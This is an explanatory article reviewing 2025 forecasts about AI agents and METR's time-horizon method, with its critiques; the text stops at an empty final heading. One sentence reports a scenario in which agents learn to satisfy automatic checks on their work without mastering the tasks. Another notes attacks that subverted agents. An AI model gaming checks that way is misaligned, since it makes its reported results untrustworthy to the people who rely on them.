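# Predictions that AI agents would stay unreliable, and the measured growth in the tasks they could complete in 2025

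## AI agents and what was predicted for them in 2025

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes many actions toward a goal without a human at each step. On its own, a language model only produces text in response to text, as in a chatbot. Developers turn it into an agent by letting its output include commands, such as opening a web page, running a program or changing a line in a file. Software carries out each command and returns the result to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the budget runs out. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, works this way. It uses a virtual computer with a command line, a text-based web browser and a visual one, so a user can ask it in a single request to find a file online, download it and process it.

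Everything in that loop other than the model is called the scaffold. This software supplies the tools, manages how much of the earlier work stays in the model's input, and starts and stops the cycle. The same model can fail a job in a crude scaffold and finish it in a good one, so any claim about what agents can do is about a model and a scaffold together. Developers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Two benchmarks recur in the forecasts for 2025. OSWorld consists of ordinary jobs on a desktop computer, such as editing a document or changing a setting. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from software projects on GitHub, and an agent solves one if the project's tests pass after its fix is applied.

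At the start of 2025, the heads of the largest AI companies expected agents to begin doing the work of employees within the year, while sceptics expected them to stay unreliable. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, was measuring a closely related quantity, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it, that METR predicts the agent will complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best agents rose from about one hour to about five during 2025.

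A forecast about agents can concern their level (how good they are at a given date) or their trend (how fast that changes), and much of the argument confused the two. Suppose an agent botches 70 office jobs out of 100 one year and 40 out of 100 the next. Customers would call it unreliable in both years, even though it had improved quickly. So anyone who predicted in January that agents would be unreliable in December had said very little about the trend.

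### The forecasts of January 2025

On 1 January 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, published 25 predictions for the year, sorted by confidence. He predicted with high confidence that AI agents would be hyped endlessly in 2025 but would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He was also highly confident that unreliability and hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact, would "continue to haunt generative AI" more broadly.

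Marcus put no number on his forecast about agents, though he did on other predictions in the same list. He predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, probably less than 5%. He also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the "Marcus-Brundage tasks", which are part of a bet he had made the day before with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about the state of AI at the end of 2027. The forecasting site Metaculus turned his list into questions for its users, published as *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts*. In November 2025, users put his chance of winning the bet at 85.5%, and the chance that AI would replace less than 10% of the global workforce that year at 99.9%.

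"Far from reliable" is harder to score because it sets no success rate, so it's unclear whether an agent that succeeds 80 times in 100 qualifies. The exception for "very narrow use cases" is also undefined, which matters most for software development, where agents did best. If programming counts as a narrow use, even an excellent coding agent would be consistent with the forecast. But if it is too large and varied a profession to count as narrow, the state of coding agents in December 2025 bears directly on whether Marcus was right.

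Two weeks later Marcus (2025) gave a longer-term forecast. The day before, OpenAI had released Tasks, a feature that lets users schedule things for ChatGPT to do, which Fortune (2025) described as the company's first rendition of agents. Marcus wrote that this time he thought the hype was right, at least in the long term. He expected companies to have "armies of them" and agents to eventually do a huge fraction of human knowledge work. But he wrote that this would not happen that year, "or next, or the one after that", and "probably not this decade" outside narrow uses. He expected 2025 to bring only demos, which "won't work all that reliably". This forecast was about the trend, and its earliest date was the end of 2027. He argued that dependable agents need common sense, sound reasoning and enough insight into other minds to infer what a user wants, all of which were missing, and that nobody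 had a principled answer to hallucination.

The optimistic forecasts of the same weeks were no more exact. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave his in a blog post that NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) dates to 6 January. Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, wrote that "in 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", and that these might "materially change the output of companies". With "may" in it the sentence can hardly fail, and "first" asks only for a handful of agents at a handful of firms. Many readers took it as a promise all the same, perhaps because the sentence before it has no hedge at all: OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

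Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, was more concrete. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport looked back on these claims a year later in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, which quotes Weil as saying that the year would bring "ChatGPT doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the CES trade show that agents were "the new digital workforce", Fortune reported. All three men led companies that stood to earn money from agents, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm but does not bear on whether any particular claim came true.

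Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the forecast that is hardest to interpret. Marcus (2025), in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, quotes him from a January interview with the Financial Times as saying that 2025 would be "the year that AI can do" what "a PhD student or an early degree professional in a field" is able to do. Amodei spoke of AI in general and did not mention agents or say how reliably AI would do this work. His forecast could mean a system that answers a doctoral student's exam questions, or one that carries a research project through several months of false starts.

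### Weak agents from people who expected strong ones

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the near future that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, was probably the clearest contrast to Marcus's view that year. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranked first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the RAND research institute. The scenario describes AI that does the work of the best human programmer on AI research by March 2027 and far exceeds the best human at every cognitive task by that December. Its entry for mid-2025 is nevertheless titled "Stumbling Agents".

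In that entry, companies advertise agents as personal assistants that will order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but struggle to get them widely used. The agents are "impressive in theory (and in cherry-picked examples), but in practice unreliable". Social media fills with stories of tasks that went hilariously wrong, and the better agents cost hundreds of dollars a month. Specialised coding agents do better. They take instructions through workplace chat and make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days. The passage about personal assistants reads much like Marcus's own writing.

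Unlike Marcus's list, the footnotes to *AI 2027* include scores that can be checked. The scenario forecast that by mid-2025 agents would score 65% on OSWorld, compared with 38% for Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and 70% for a typical skilled but non-expert person, and that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified. People outside the project also expected agents to stumble. Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its warnings that advanced AI could be catastrophic, reviewed the scenario section by section in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. His entire comment on the mid-2025 section was "Full agreement."

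The predictions in AI 2027 and those of Marcus differ after 2025. For early 2026, AI 2027 predicted a score of 80% on OSWorld and an agent still bad at simple jobs that take a long time, "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". For early 2027, it predicted that AI would do all the coding. The forecast through the end of 2026 was based largely on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, and AI 2027 described it as much better grounded than the later part. For 2027, it treated progress up to about five times slower or faster as plausible. A note added in November 2025 explained that, at publication, the writers had considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

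Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also had a low opinion of current agents and was confident that they would improve, but much more slowly. He spoke in October 2025, when most of the year's results were in, so only his remarks about future agents are a forecast. Patel's interview with him, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, opens with his objection to the phrase "year of agents", which he thought an over-prediction. He preferred "the decade of agents". He used Claude and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, every day and found them extremely impressive. But he said a manager would not yet give them the work of an employee or intern because "they just don't work". He said they lacked intelligence, handled images and computer screens poorly, and did not remember what people taught them. He called these problems tractable and said of the agents, "They're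 going to get better".

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, asked Karpathy why he predicted ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy answered that "it just feels like a decade to me", an intuition he based on about 15 years of watching predictions in the field succeed and fail. At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He now thinks the project was far too early, because language models only became good enough to support such an agent years later. Fortune (2025) treated the interview as a blow to the industry and reported his warning that companies were exaggerating what agents could do.

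Some of the disagreement was about what "agent" meant. The software developer Simon Willison had decided that 2025 was the year of agents only the day before he came across the Karpathy interview. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy used the term differently. Willison defines an agent as a model that runs tools in a loop to reach a goal, and by that definition agents had clearly arrived. Karpathy means a colleague one could hire. The products OpenAI was selling met Willison's definition, though Altman's talk of agents joining the workforce suggests Karpathy's.

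### Forecasts of a plateau

The table lists what each forecast claimed and what would have counted against it. Only *AI 2027* gave a number or test for its claims about agents, so for the other forecasts the last column is an interpretation of their wording.

| Forecast | Level | Trend | What would have been a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 1 January 2025 | Far from reliable throughout 2025, narrow uses possibly excepted | None stated | Agents that people could trust with varied work by December 2025 |
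| Marcus, mid-January 2025 | Demos only in 2025 | Slow: broad knowledge work after 2027, probably after the decade's end | Agents doing much of the world's knowledge work by the end of 2027 |
| Altman, 6 January 2025 | The first agents may join the workforce in 2025 | None stated | No company's output changed by agents that year; with "may", strictly nothing |
| Amodei, January 2025, quoted by Marcus | AI matches a PhD student or junior professional in 2025 | None stated | No system able to do a beginner's ordinary work in a field |
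| *AI 2027*, 3 April 2025 | Unreliable in mid-2025; 65% on OSWorld, 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Fast: AI equal to the best human coder in March 2027 | Scores well off those figures, or assistants already dependable in mid-2025 |
| Karpathy, October 2025, in Patel | Not yet able to do an employee's job | Steady gains over about ten years | Agents filling an intern's job within two or three years, or still unable to by the late 2030s |

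The trend column has fewer entries than such a heated debate might lead readers to expect. Few sceptics explicitly forecast a plateau, and the table contains no explicit forecast that agents would stop improving, in 2025 or at any other date.

Under "Low confidence" in his New Year list, Marcus wrote that 2025 might pass without a "GPT-5 level" model, by which he meant a huge leap in every area that the field would generally acknowledge. He suggested that progress might instead be uneven, with models like OpenAI's o1 that were quite good where developers could manufacture high-quality training data and only incrementally better than GPT-4 elsewhere. He also counted as confirmed his older prediction that scaling, the practice of improving models by making them bigger and training them on more data, would run into diminishing returns. Diminishing returns from scaling would slow agents down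 if companies had no other way to improve models, but o1, his own example, owed its gains to a different kind of training.

By August Marcus had gone further, writing that he seriously doubted "that LLMs will ever yield the substrate we need" (LLMs are large language models). He thought agents required neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules and symbols, together with detailed internal models of the world. Around the end of the year he told Newport that the technology behind current agents would never be capable of delivering on the companies' promises. He gave no date for this forecast and did not place the limit he predicted on any scale, so agents could double the length of task they complete several times without reaching it. Neither growth in METR's measure nor a year of botched calendar entries can therefore settle whether he was right.

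*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, includes one called "The Plateau". In that scenario, a "data wall" limits progress by 2026, models still make mistakes in basic reasoning, and agents learn to satisfy the automatic checks on their work without mastering the tasks. The report presents this as one possible future among several, not as a prediction.

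### Gradings of the forecasts

With five months of 2025 left, Marcus reviewed his own forecast and concluded that it had held. He acknowledged that all the big companies had introduced agents, but said that to his knowledge none was reliable, except maybe in very narrow uses. His evidence varied in quality. Some was anecdotal, from disappointed users on Reddit and X and customers of Manus, an agent that was briefly popular in March. Some came from OpenAI, which warned in its announcement that ChatGPT agent "can still make mistakes". He also cited a start-up's bookkeeping test on a year of real accounts, in which errors grew over time, though he noted that the test was run before ChatGPT agent came out. Another source was a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, with failure rates of 70% on some tasks. He argued more generally that a job with many steps gives an unreliable system many chances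 to go wrong.

One passage of that essay hints at how high Marcus's bar for reliability is. Researchers had tried to subvert a range of agents, and even against the most secure system, 1.45% of attacks succeeded. He wrote that an important public system which attackers can beat in 0.001% of attempts "is a mess". That figure concerns deliberate attacks, which an adversary can keep repeating, so it does not translate directly into a standard for everyday errors. Still, people expect that kind of dependability from a bank, and a measure based on succeeding half the time falls far short of it.

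Newport reviewed the optimists' predictions in early January 2026, a year after Altman's post, and concluded that none had come true. No equivalent of Claude Code or Codex had appeared for other kinds of work. ChatGPT agent fell "laughably short" of taking over major parts of anyone's job, and once spent fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. He concluded that nobody yet knows how to build the digital employees that the companies had announced. Newport takes Altman's sentence to mean that agents would join the workforce generally. If it meant only that the first few agents would change the output of some companies, the most relevant evidence is the coding agents, which Newport sets aside as an exception.

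His account gets two details wrong. Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched its Codex agent that spring, so they became adept during the year he is grading, not "in previous years" as he writes. Karpathy shared Marcus's low opinion of current agents but expected the same line of products to keep improving for a decade, so it is wrong to present him as implicitly agreeing that the technology would never deliver.

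The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026), which rates the passage about impressive but unreliable agents "broadly accurate" and adds that coding agents were possibly slightly more reliable than expected. It also finds that agents struggled to gain widespread use in 2025, as the scenario predicted. To show the contrast with coding agents, it quotes a September 2025 statement that Claude Code was already earning at a rate of over $500 million a year, with usage up more than tenfold in three months.

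The authors give their numerical predictions a lower mark, estimating that progress ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged by category. A plain average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but they don't use it because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider less informative about how soon powerful AI will arrive.

SWE-bench Verified was the clearest shortfall. The best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, against the forecast 85%. Agents made about a fifth of the expected gain if the starting score was 72%, which the forecasters gave as the best score when they wrote. They made about half of it if the starting score was about 65%, the figure used in *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Predictions were also too high in a survey on 2025 benchmarks by AI Digest, a project that explains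 AI progress to the public. Marcus recommended the survey to his readers, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses it. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%.

The forecast for everyday computer use was more accurate. A second LessWrong post, *Checking in on AI-2027*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% on OSWorld on 29 September 2025. It calls the scenario's forecast of 65% essentially right, with the actual score a month late and three points short. Four days later Agent S3, a scaffold using OpenAI's GPT-5, reached 70%, the score the scenario gives for a typical skilled person. Agent S3 made ten attempts at each task and chose the best, so the 70% overstates how often the same model would succeed for a user who asks once and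 gets one attempt.

To track growth in the tasks agents can complete, the AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's measurements of the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent is likely to succeed four times in five. In 2025 the measured horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's April 2025 forecasting model in which AI matches the best human coder by March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project published that spring, but the project says that curve contained an error. Over the year, the project moved back its estimates of when AI would match the best human coder.

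## How METR turns test results into a task length

The horizon figures that the AI Futures Project used to grade its scenario come from a method that METR published in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out to compare models of very different ability on one scale, which ordinary benchmarks don't provide. GPT-2, a model from 2019, scores zero on a test hard enough to challenge a 2025 model, while recent models get nearly full marks on any test that GPT-2 can partly pass. METR therefore measures both easy and hard tasks by human working time and places each model on that scale by its time horizon.

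### The tasks

METR's first suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, which take people from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning engineering, each set at eight hours. The other 66 were "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds.

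| Task | Human time | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find the shell script | 3 seconds | Choose which of four file names belongs to a shell script |
| Wikipedia research | 1 minute | Look up a simple fact and answer a question about it |
| Simulation bug | 9 minutes | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| Data conversion | 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
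| Trading tool | 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool that replays past trades so that it runs on a graphics processor, aiming for 30 times the speed |

METR wrote the SWAA tasks to extend its measurements to older models. GPT-3 scored zero on HCAST, whose shortest tasks take about a minute, so METR could not use HCAST alone to measure progress since 2019. METR drafted 71 SWAA tasks without running any model on them and dropped the ones that more than one person failed. Few tasks fall between the SWAA questions and HCAST tasks of about four minutes, and success rates drop abruptly across that gap, so METR cannot precisely estimate a model's horizon if it falls there.

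Each HCAST task comes with written instructions, usually some code or data to start from, and a program that scores the result. The tasks are self-contained, so an experienced outsider can do them without the knowledge of a company's codebase or priorities that real jobs usually require. The HCAST designers mostly aimed for realistic tasks that a professional with a few years' experience could do, whereas many benchmark designers pick problems because current models fail them. People completed every task at least once, which confirmed that the instructions were sufficient.

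### Timing the people

METR uses the term "baseliners" for the people it timed, and their time on a task is the human baseline. For TH1, METR used more than 800 of their attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST they worked in the same computer environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating.

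A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If three people need 20, 30 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is about 38 minutes and the ordinary average about 47. METR chose the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts distort it less and because it predicted the agents' results better. In a METR note published nine months later, one of the paper's main authors estimated that the ordinary average would have made the times about 25% longer.

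METR handled its other two collections differently. It set the length of every RE-Bench task at eight hours and measured how good a result people reached in about that time. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the standard the agents had to meet. METR staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web application, because the usual recording setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, more than some of the tasks take.

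Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and METR left the failures out of the timings. It did so partly because estimating how success rises with time would have taken many more attempts on every task. Kwa and colleagues also thought that many people failed for reasons irrelevant to a model, such as boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. But leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish a task in three hours and four others give up after six, METR records three hours. The problem is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the people succeeded, and it leads METR to understate the horizons of strong agents.

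METR also calculated the baseliners' own 50% horizon, using the formula it applies to agents, and got about 1.5 hours, although it paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low, because the pay scheme rewarded giving up on a hard task and moving to another. A forum post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, uses the human success rates anyway and defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which it is more reliable than the baseliners. On that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The faster figure depends on the human success rates that METR distrusts. It also depends on where the model's success curve crosses the human one, and if the two have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model can move that point a long way.

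### From pass rates to a horizon

METR ran each agent about eight times on each task. The agents had the same tools as the human baseliners, and most models worked in a basic scaffold that let them run Python code and command-line instructions. METR marked each run as a pass or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, the pass mark on HCAST is the target the human baseliners also had to reach, and on RE-Bench it is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

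For each agent, METR fits this formula to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the agent completes a task, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is as long as the agent's horizon, log h − log t is zero, and σ(0) = 1/2, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

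The software finds the values of h and β that best fit the agent's results across the whole suite. METR therefore doesn't need a task exactly as long as the horizon, though the estimate is better when many tasks are close to that length. HCAST and SWAA contain families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and METR gives each task in a larger family less weight so that one type of puzzle doesn't dominate. A task in a family of n tasks has weight 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

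The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of success equal (h/t)^β. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. At 12 minutes, h/t is 60/12, or 5, and a success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so 5^β = 4. That gives β = log 4 / log 5, or about 0.86. For a four-hour task, h/t is 60/240, or 1/4, and (1/4)^0.86 gives odds of about 0.30, which is a success rate of about 23%.

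With the same two values, the agent's predicted success rate is about 65% on a half-hour task, 36% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. So this agent can sometimes complete an eight-hour task but will still fail about a third of half-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

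METR's best-known graph plots each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date, with the horizon on a logarithmic scale so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. In its 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### How well the curve fits

The formula assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so going from three minutes to 30 counts as the same increase in difficulty as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption using results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in TH1.1, METR's enlarged suite of January 2026. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task was barely harder for the AI systems than a three-minute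 one. Elsewhere the relationship was close to METR's assumption. The flexible curve also better predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

METR's recordings suggest one possible cause. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 of them and estimated that, on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A "ten-minute" task may therefore contain only a few minutes of problem-solving, about as much as a shorter one. If so, METR's scale probably exaggerates the progress of models whose horizons rose through that range, such as those released between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and o1, at 39. The flat stretch cannot explain the growth measured in 2025, because the best agents were already at about an hour when the year began.

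METR found and corrected a smaller error in its fitting procedure. The software included a penalty on large values of β, a standard way to keep a fit from following noise too closely. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that the penalty had made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, making progress look somewhat faster than it was.

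The time a task takes humans is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. Kwa and colleagues found that agents' success rates varied widely among tasks of equal length, and another forum post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes this its main objection. It argues that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, and that unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. By its calculation, METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It adds that correcting them moves forecasts of future AI by no more than about a year, because the correction lowers all the horizons together.

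### What the number does not measure

The METR note defines a time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace at a 50% success rate. The first misreading it lists is that a five-hour horizon means an agent can work alone for five hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than a person would. A long run also does not show that an agent has a long horizon. In a sample of 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which an agent can do until its budget runs out.

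The number is also less precise than the usual figure in hours and minutes suggests. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, ran from under two hours to more than 20. The note's author wrote that he had no idea whether the model's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

METR calculates those intervals by resampling, which means recalculating the horizon thousands of times on random selections of its task families, tasks and runs. The intervals show how much the horizon depends on which tasks are in the suite, but they don't include uncertainty in the human times, which are the subject of much of the criticism of METR's graph.

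### Witkin's case against the human timings

Nathan Witkin concludes in his essay *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved". He grants that METR was open about how artificial its tasks are, but he mainly argues that its data on how long humans take to do them are so poor that the hours and minutes on the vertical axis mean very little.

Witkin first argues that nobody can generalise from three people to "humans". About 140 engineers made 563 attempts on the full HCAST collection, around four each, and METR's paper used 286 successful attempts for 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task. Such a small sample is a good reason to distrust the length of any single task. It matters less for a horizon fitted to the whole suite, because some task lengths will be overestimated and others underestimated. When Kwa and colleagues multiplied every task's length by a random factor drawn from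 the actual spread of baseline times, their projected date for AI that could do a month's work barely moved. That test covers only independent errors, and several of the times came from the same people, so a slow engineer may have inflated the estimated lengths of four tasks at once.

Witkin also objects that METR recruited its baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The sample is unrepresentative, but he doesn't show whether this made the measured times too long or too short. Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were probably much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would make the tasks look shorter and the agents weaker. METR adds in its note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster still. The same agent would have a longer horizon when measured against a typical engineer than against an elite one, and METR's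 figure falls somewhere between the two.

He also objects that METR paid people by the hour, at $50–100, so that slow work earned more. METR also paid a bonus for success, equal to half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person earned a further bonus at the full rate. Witkin replies that only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so most people still earned more by working slowly. That is true only if they had no other task to start. A baseliner on $80 an hour who stretches a task from noon to one o'clock earns another $80, but starting the next task at noon would earn the same $80 and offer new bonuses. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite problem, that the scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Those attempts mostly ended as failures, which METR excluded.

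Witkin's strongest point is that the baseliners lacked context. The HCAST paper acknowledges that they had little or no experience of the tasks and sometimes worked outside their speciality. In the 50 recordings that METR reviewed, people spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to set up a particular network connection. An engineer who does that kind of work every week would not need those reminders.

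Witkin's remaining objection is that agents may pass some tasks by recalling memorised answers, without having the skill the tasks are meant to test. About 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families METR used. Of these, 11 had public solutions, and in another 10 the tasks themselves were public.

*How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, adds that the problem was worst in the range of task lengths that mattered most in 2025. It counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that the best agents were passing through, and notes that their topics are public. An AI company could train its models on similar problems, perhaps without intending to affect the graph. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth also rests on the preceding six years and on similar trends in other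 datasets. That is a fair defence of the long-run trend, but it doesn't do much to support the horizon measured for any particular model from 2025.

### The pull-request test

The best evidence for Witkin's point about context comes from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues took five recent problems from one of METR's internal code repositories and split one in two. The problems were real work and were not public, so no model could have trained on the answers. The repository's maintainers, who are responsible for its code and review proposed changes before accepting them, fixed the problems themselves. Outside contractors from the baseliner pool attempted some of the problems, and three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, attempted all of them. Maintainers then graded the solutions by hand, as they would a colleague's. A score of 1 meant that they could accept the change as it was,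 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 that it needed small corrections first.

Only four of the problems have times for both groups.

| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | Contractor's time relative to maintainer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 | 16 times |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 | 5.5 times |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (slightly different version) | 1 | 14 times |
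| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 | 18.6 times |

The paper summarises these results as showing that maintainers were 5–18 times faster. Witkin takes them as near-proof that METR overstates human completion times, and therefore the agents' abilities. He argues that if a specialist could do a task listed at five hours in one hour, the five-hour figure is misleading about how well an agent could replace that specialist.

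Four problems are too few to support a correction factor, and three of them took the maintainers only five minutes, but they show why the difference can be so large. Issue 11 required simple comments in ten Python files, which was easy for someone who knew the code. The contractor needed more than an hour and a half, and the models never completed it satisfactorily in about 30 runs. Contractors lost time because they did not know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

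Kwa and colleagues compared the models' results with the success rates METR's curves predicted. The models did much worse than predicted when the maintainers' times set each problem's length, and about as well as predicted when the contractors' times did. METR's scale therefore appears to work for a skilled person new to the project, but to overstate what agents can do relative to someone who already knows it. Kwa and colleagues similarly conclude that horizons correspond better to the labour of a "low-context human". Because these problems were not public, the match with the contractors' times is also weak evidence against Witkin's worry that memorised answers had greatly inflated the curves.

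### Whether the bias changes the trend

The usual reply to Witkin is that errors in the human times change the level of the graph but not its slope. If METR's times are all five times too long, every agent's horizon is also five times too long. Correcting the error would move the whole line down by the same distance on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues use o1 as an example. Its horizon of 39 minutes is about eight doublings short of a working month, so at 218 days per doubling, a model would reach a month about 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's horizon delays that date by only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time delays it by 4.8 years.

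The same arithmetic applies to the pull-request test. If METR's times were 5 to 18 times longer than a maintainer's on every task, and task length doubled every seven months, agents would reach any given level about 16 to 29 months later than the graph shows. An error of that size would be serious for anyone deciding whether to replace an engineer today, but modest for a forecast that reaches into the 2030s.

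Witkin answers that the bias varies between tasks, partly because contamination affects only some of them. He also expects specialists to save more time on long tasks than on short ones, because nobody can answer a three-second question much faster, whereas an expert might finish an "eight-hour" job in a fraction of the time. Correcting the times would then reduce the estimates for long tasks by a larger proportion than those for short tasks, and the doubling time would lengthen.

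In 2025, the measured horizon of the best agents METR tested went from roughly one hour to roughly five hours, which is about 2.3 doublings. If METR's task times are five times too long for tasks of every length, the true change was from 12 minutes to one hour, which is still 2.3 doublings. If they are twice too long for one-hour tasks and five times too long for five-hour tasks, as Witkin suspects, the true change was from 30 minutes to one hour, a single doubling. If they are ten times too long for one-hour tasks and five times too long for five-hour tasks, the true change was from six minutes to one hour, or 3.3 doublings, and METR has understated the growth.

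The limited evidence suggests a larger error on short tasks. In the pull-request test, contractors took 14 to 18.6 times as long as maintainers on the five-minute problems but only 5.5 times as long on the 20-minute one. METR found a similar pattern in SWE-bench Verified, for which annotators had estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Four fixes with estimates under 15 minutes took METR's baseliners 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two with estimates of one to four hours took them two to three hours. When METR calculated horizons for SWE-bench Verified from the annotators' estimates, the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on its own suite. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotators underestimated the time needed for easy fixes, which would make the 70-day doubling time too short. These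 comparisons cover only ten tasks and concern familiarity with a codebase. They don't show how much time a graphics-processor specialist would save on an eight-hour graphics-processor task, which is closer to what Witkin has in mind.

Such an error would have a limited effect on the long-run trend, because the trend covers almost 12 doublings, from a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. If METR's times were accurate for the shortest tasks and three times too long for the longest, about 1.6 of those doublings would disappear, and the doubling time would rise from roughly seven months to eight. The METR note makes the same argument in general terms. But over 2025 alone, the same threefold error for the longest tasks would turn a rise from one hour to five hours into a rise from one hour to an hour and 40 minutes.

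This is a real possibility, because METR has timed few people on long tasks. In the January post that introduced TH1.1, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the task lengths in the whole suite are experts' estimates. The METR note says that a colleague, Tom Cunningham, warned that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

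### The reanalysis of November 2026

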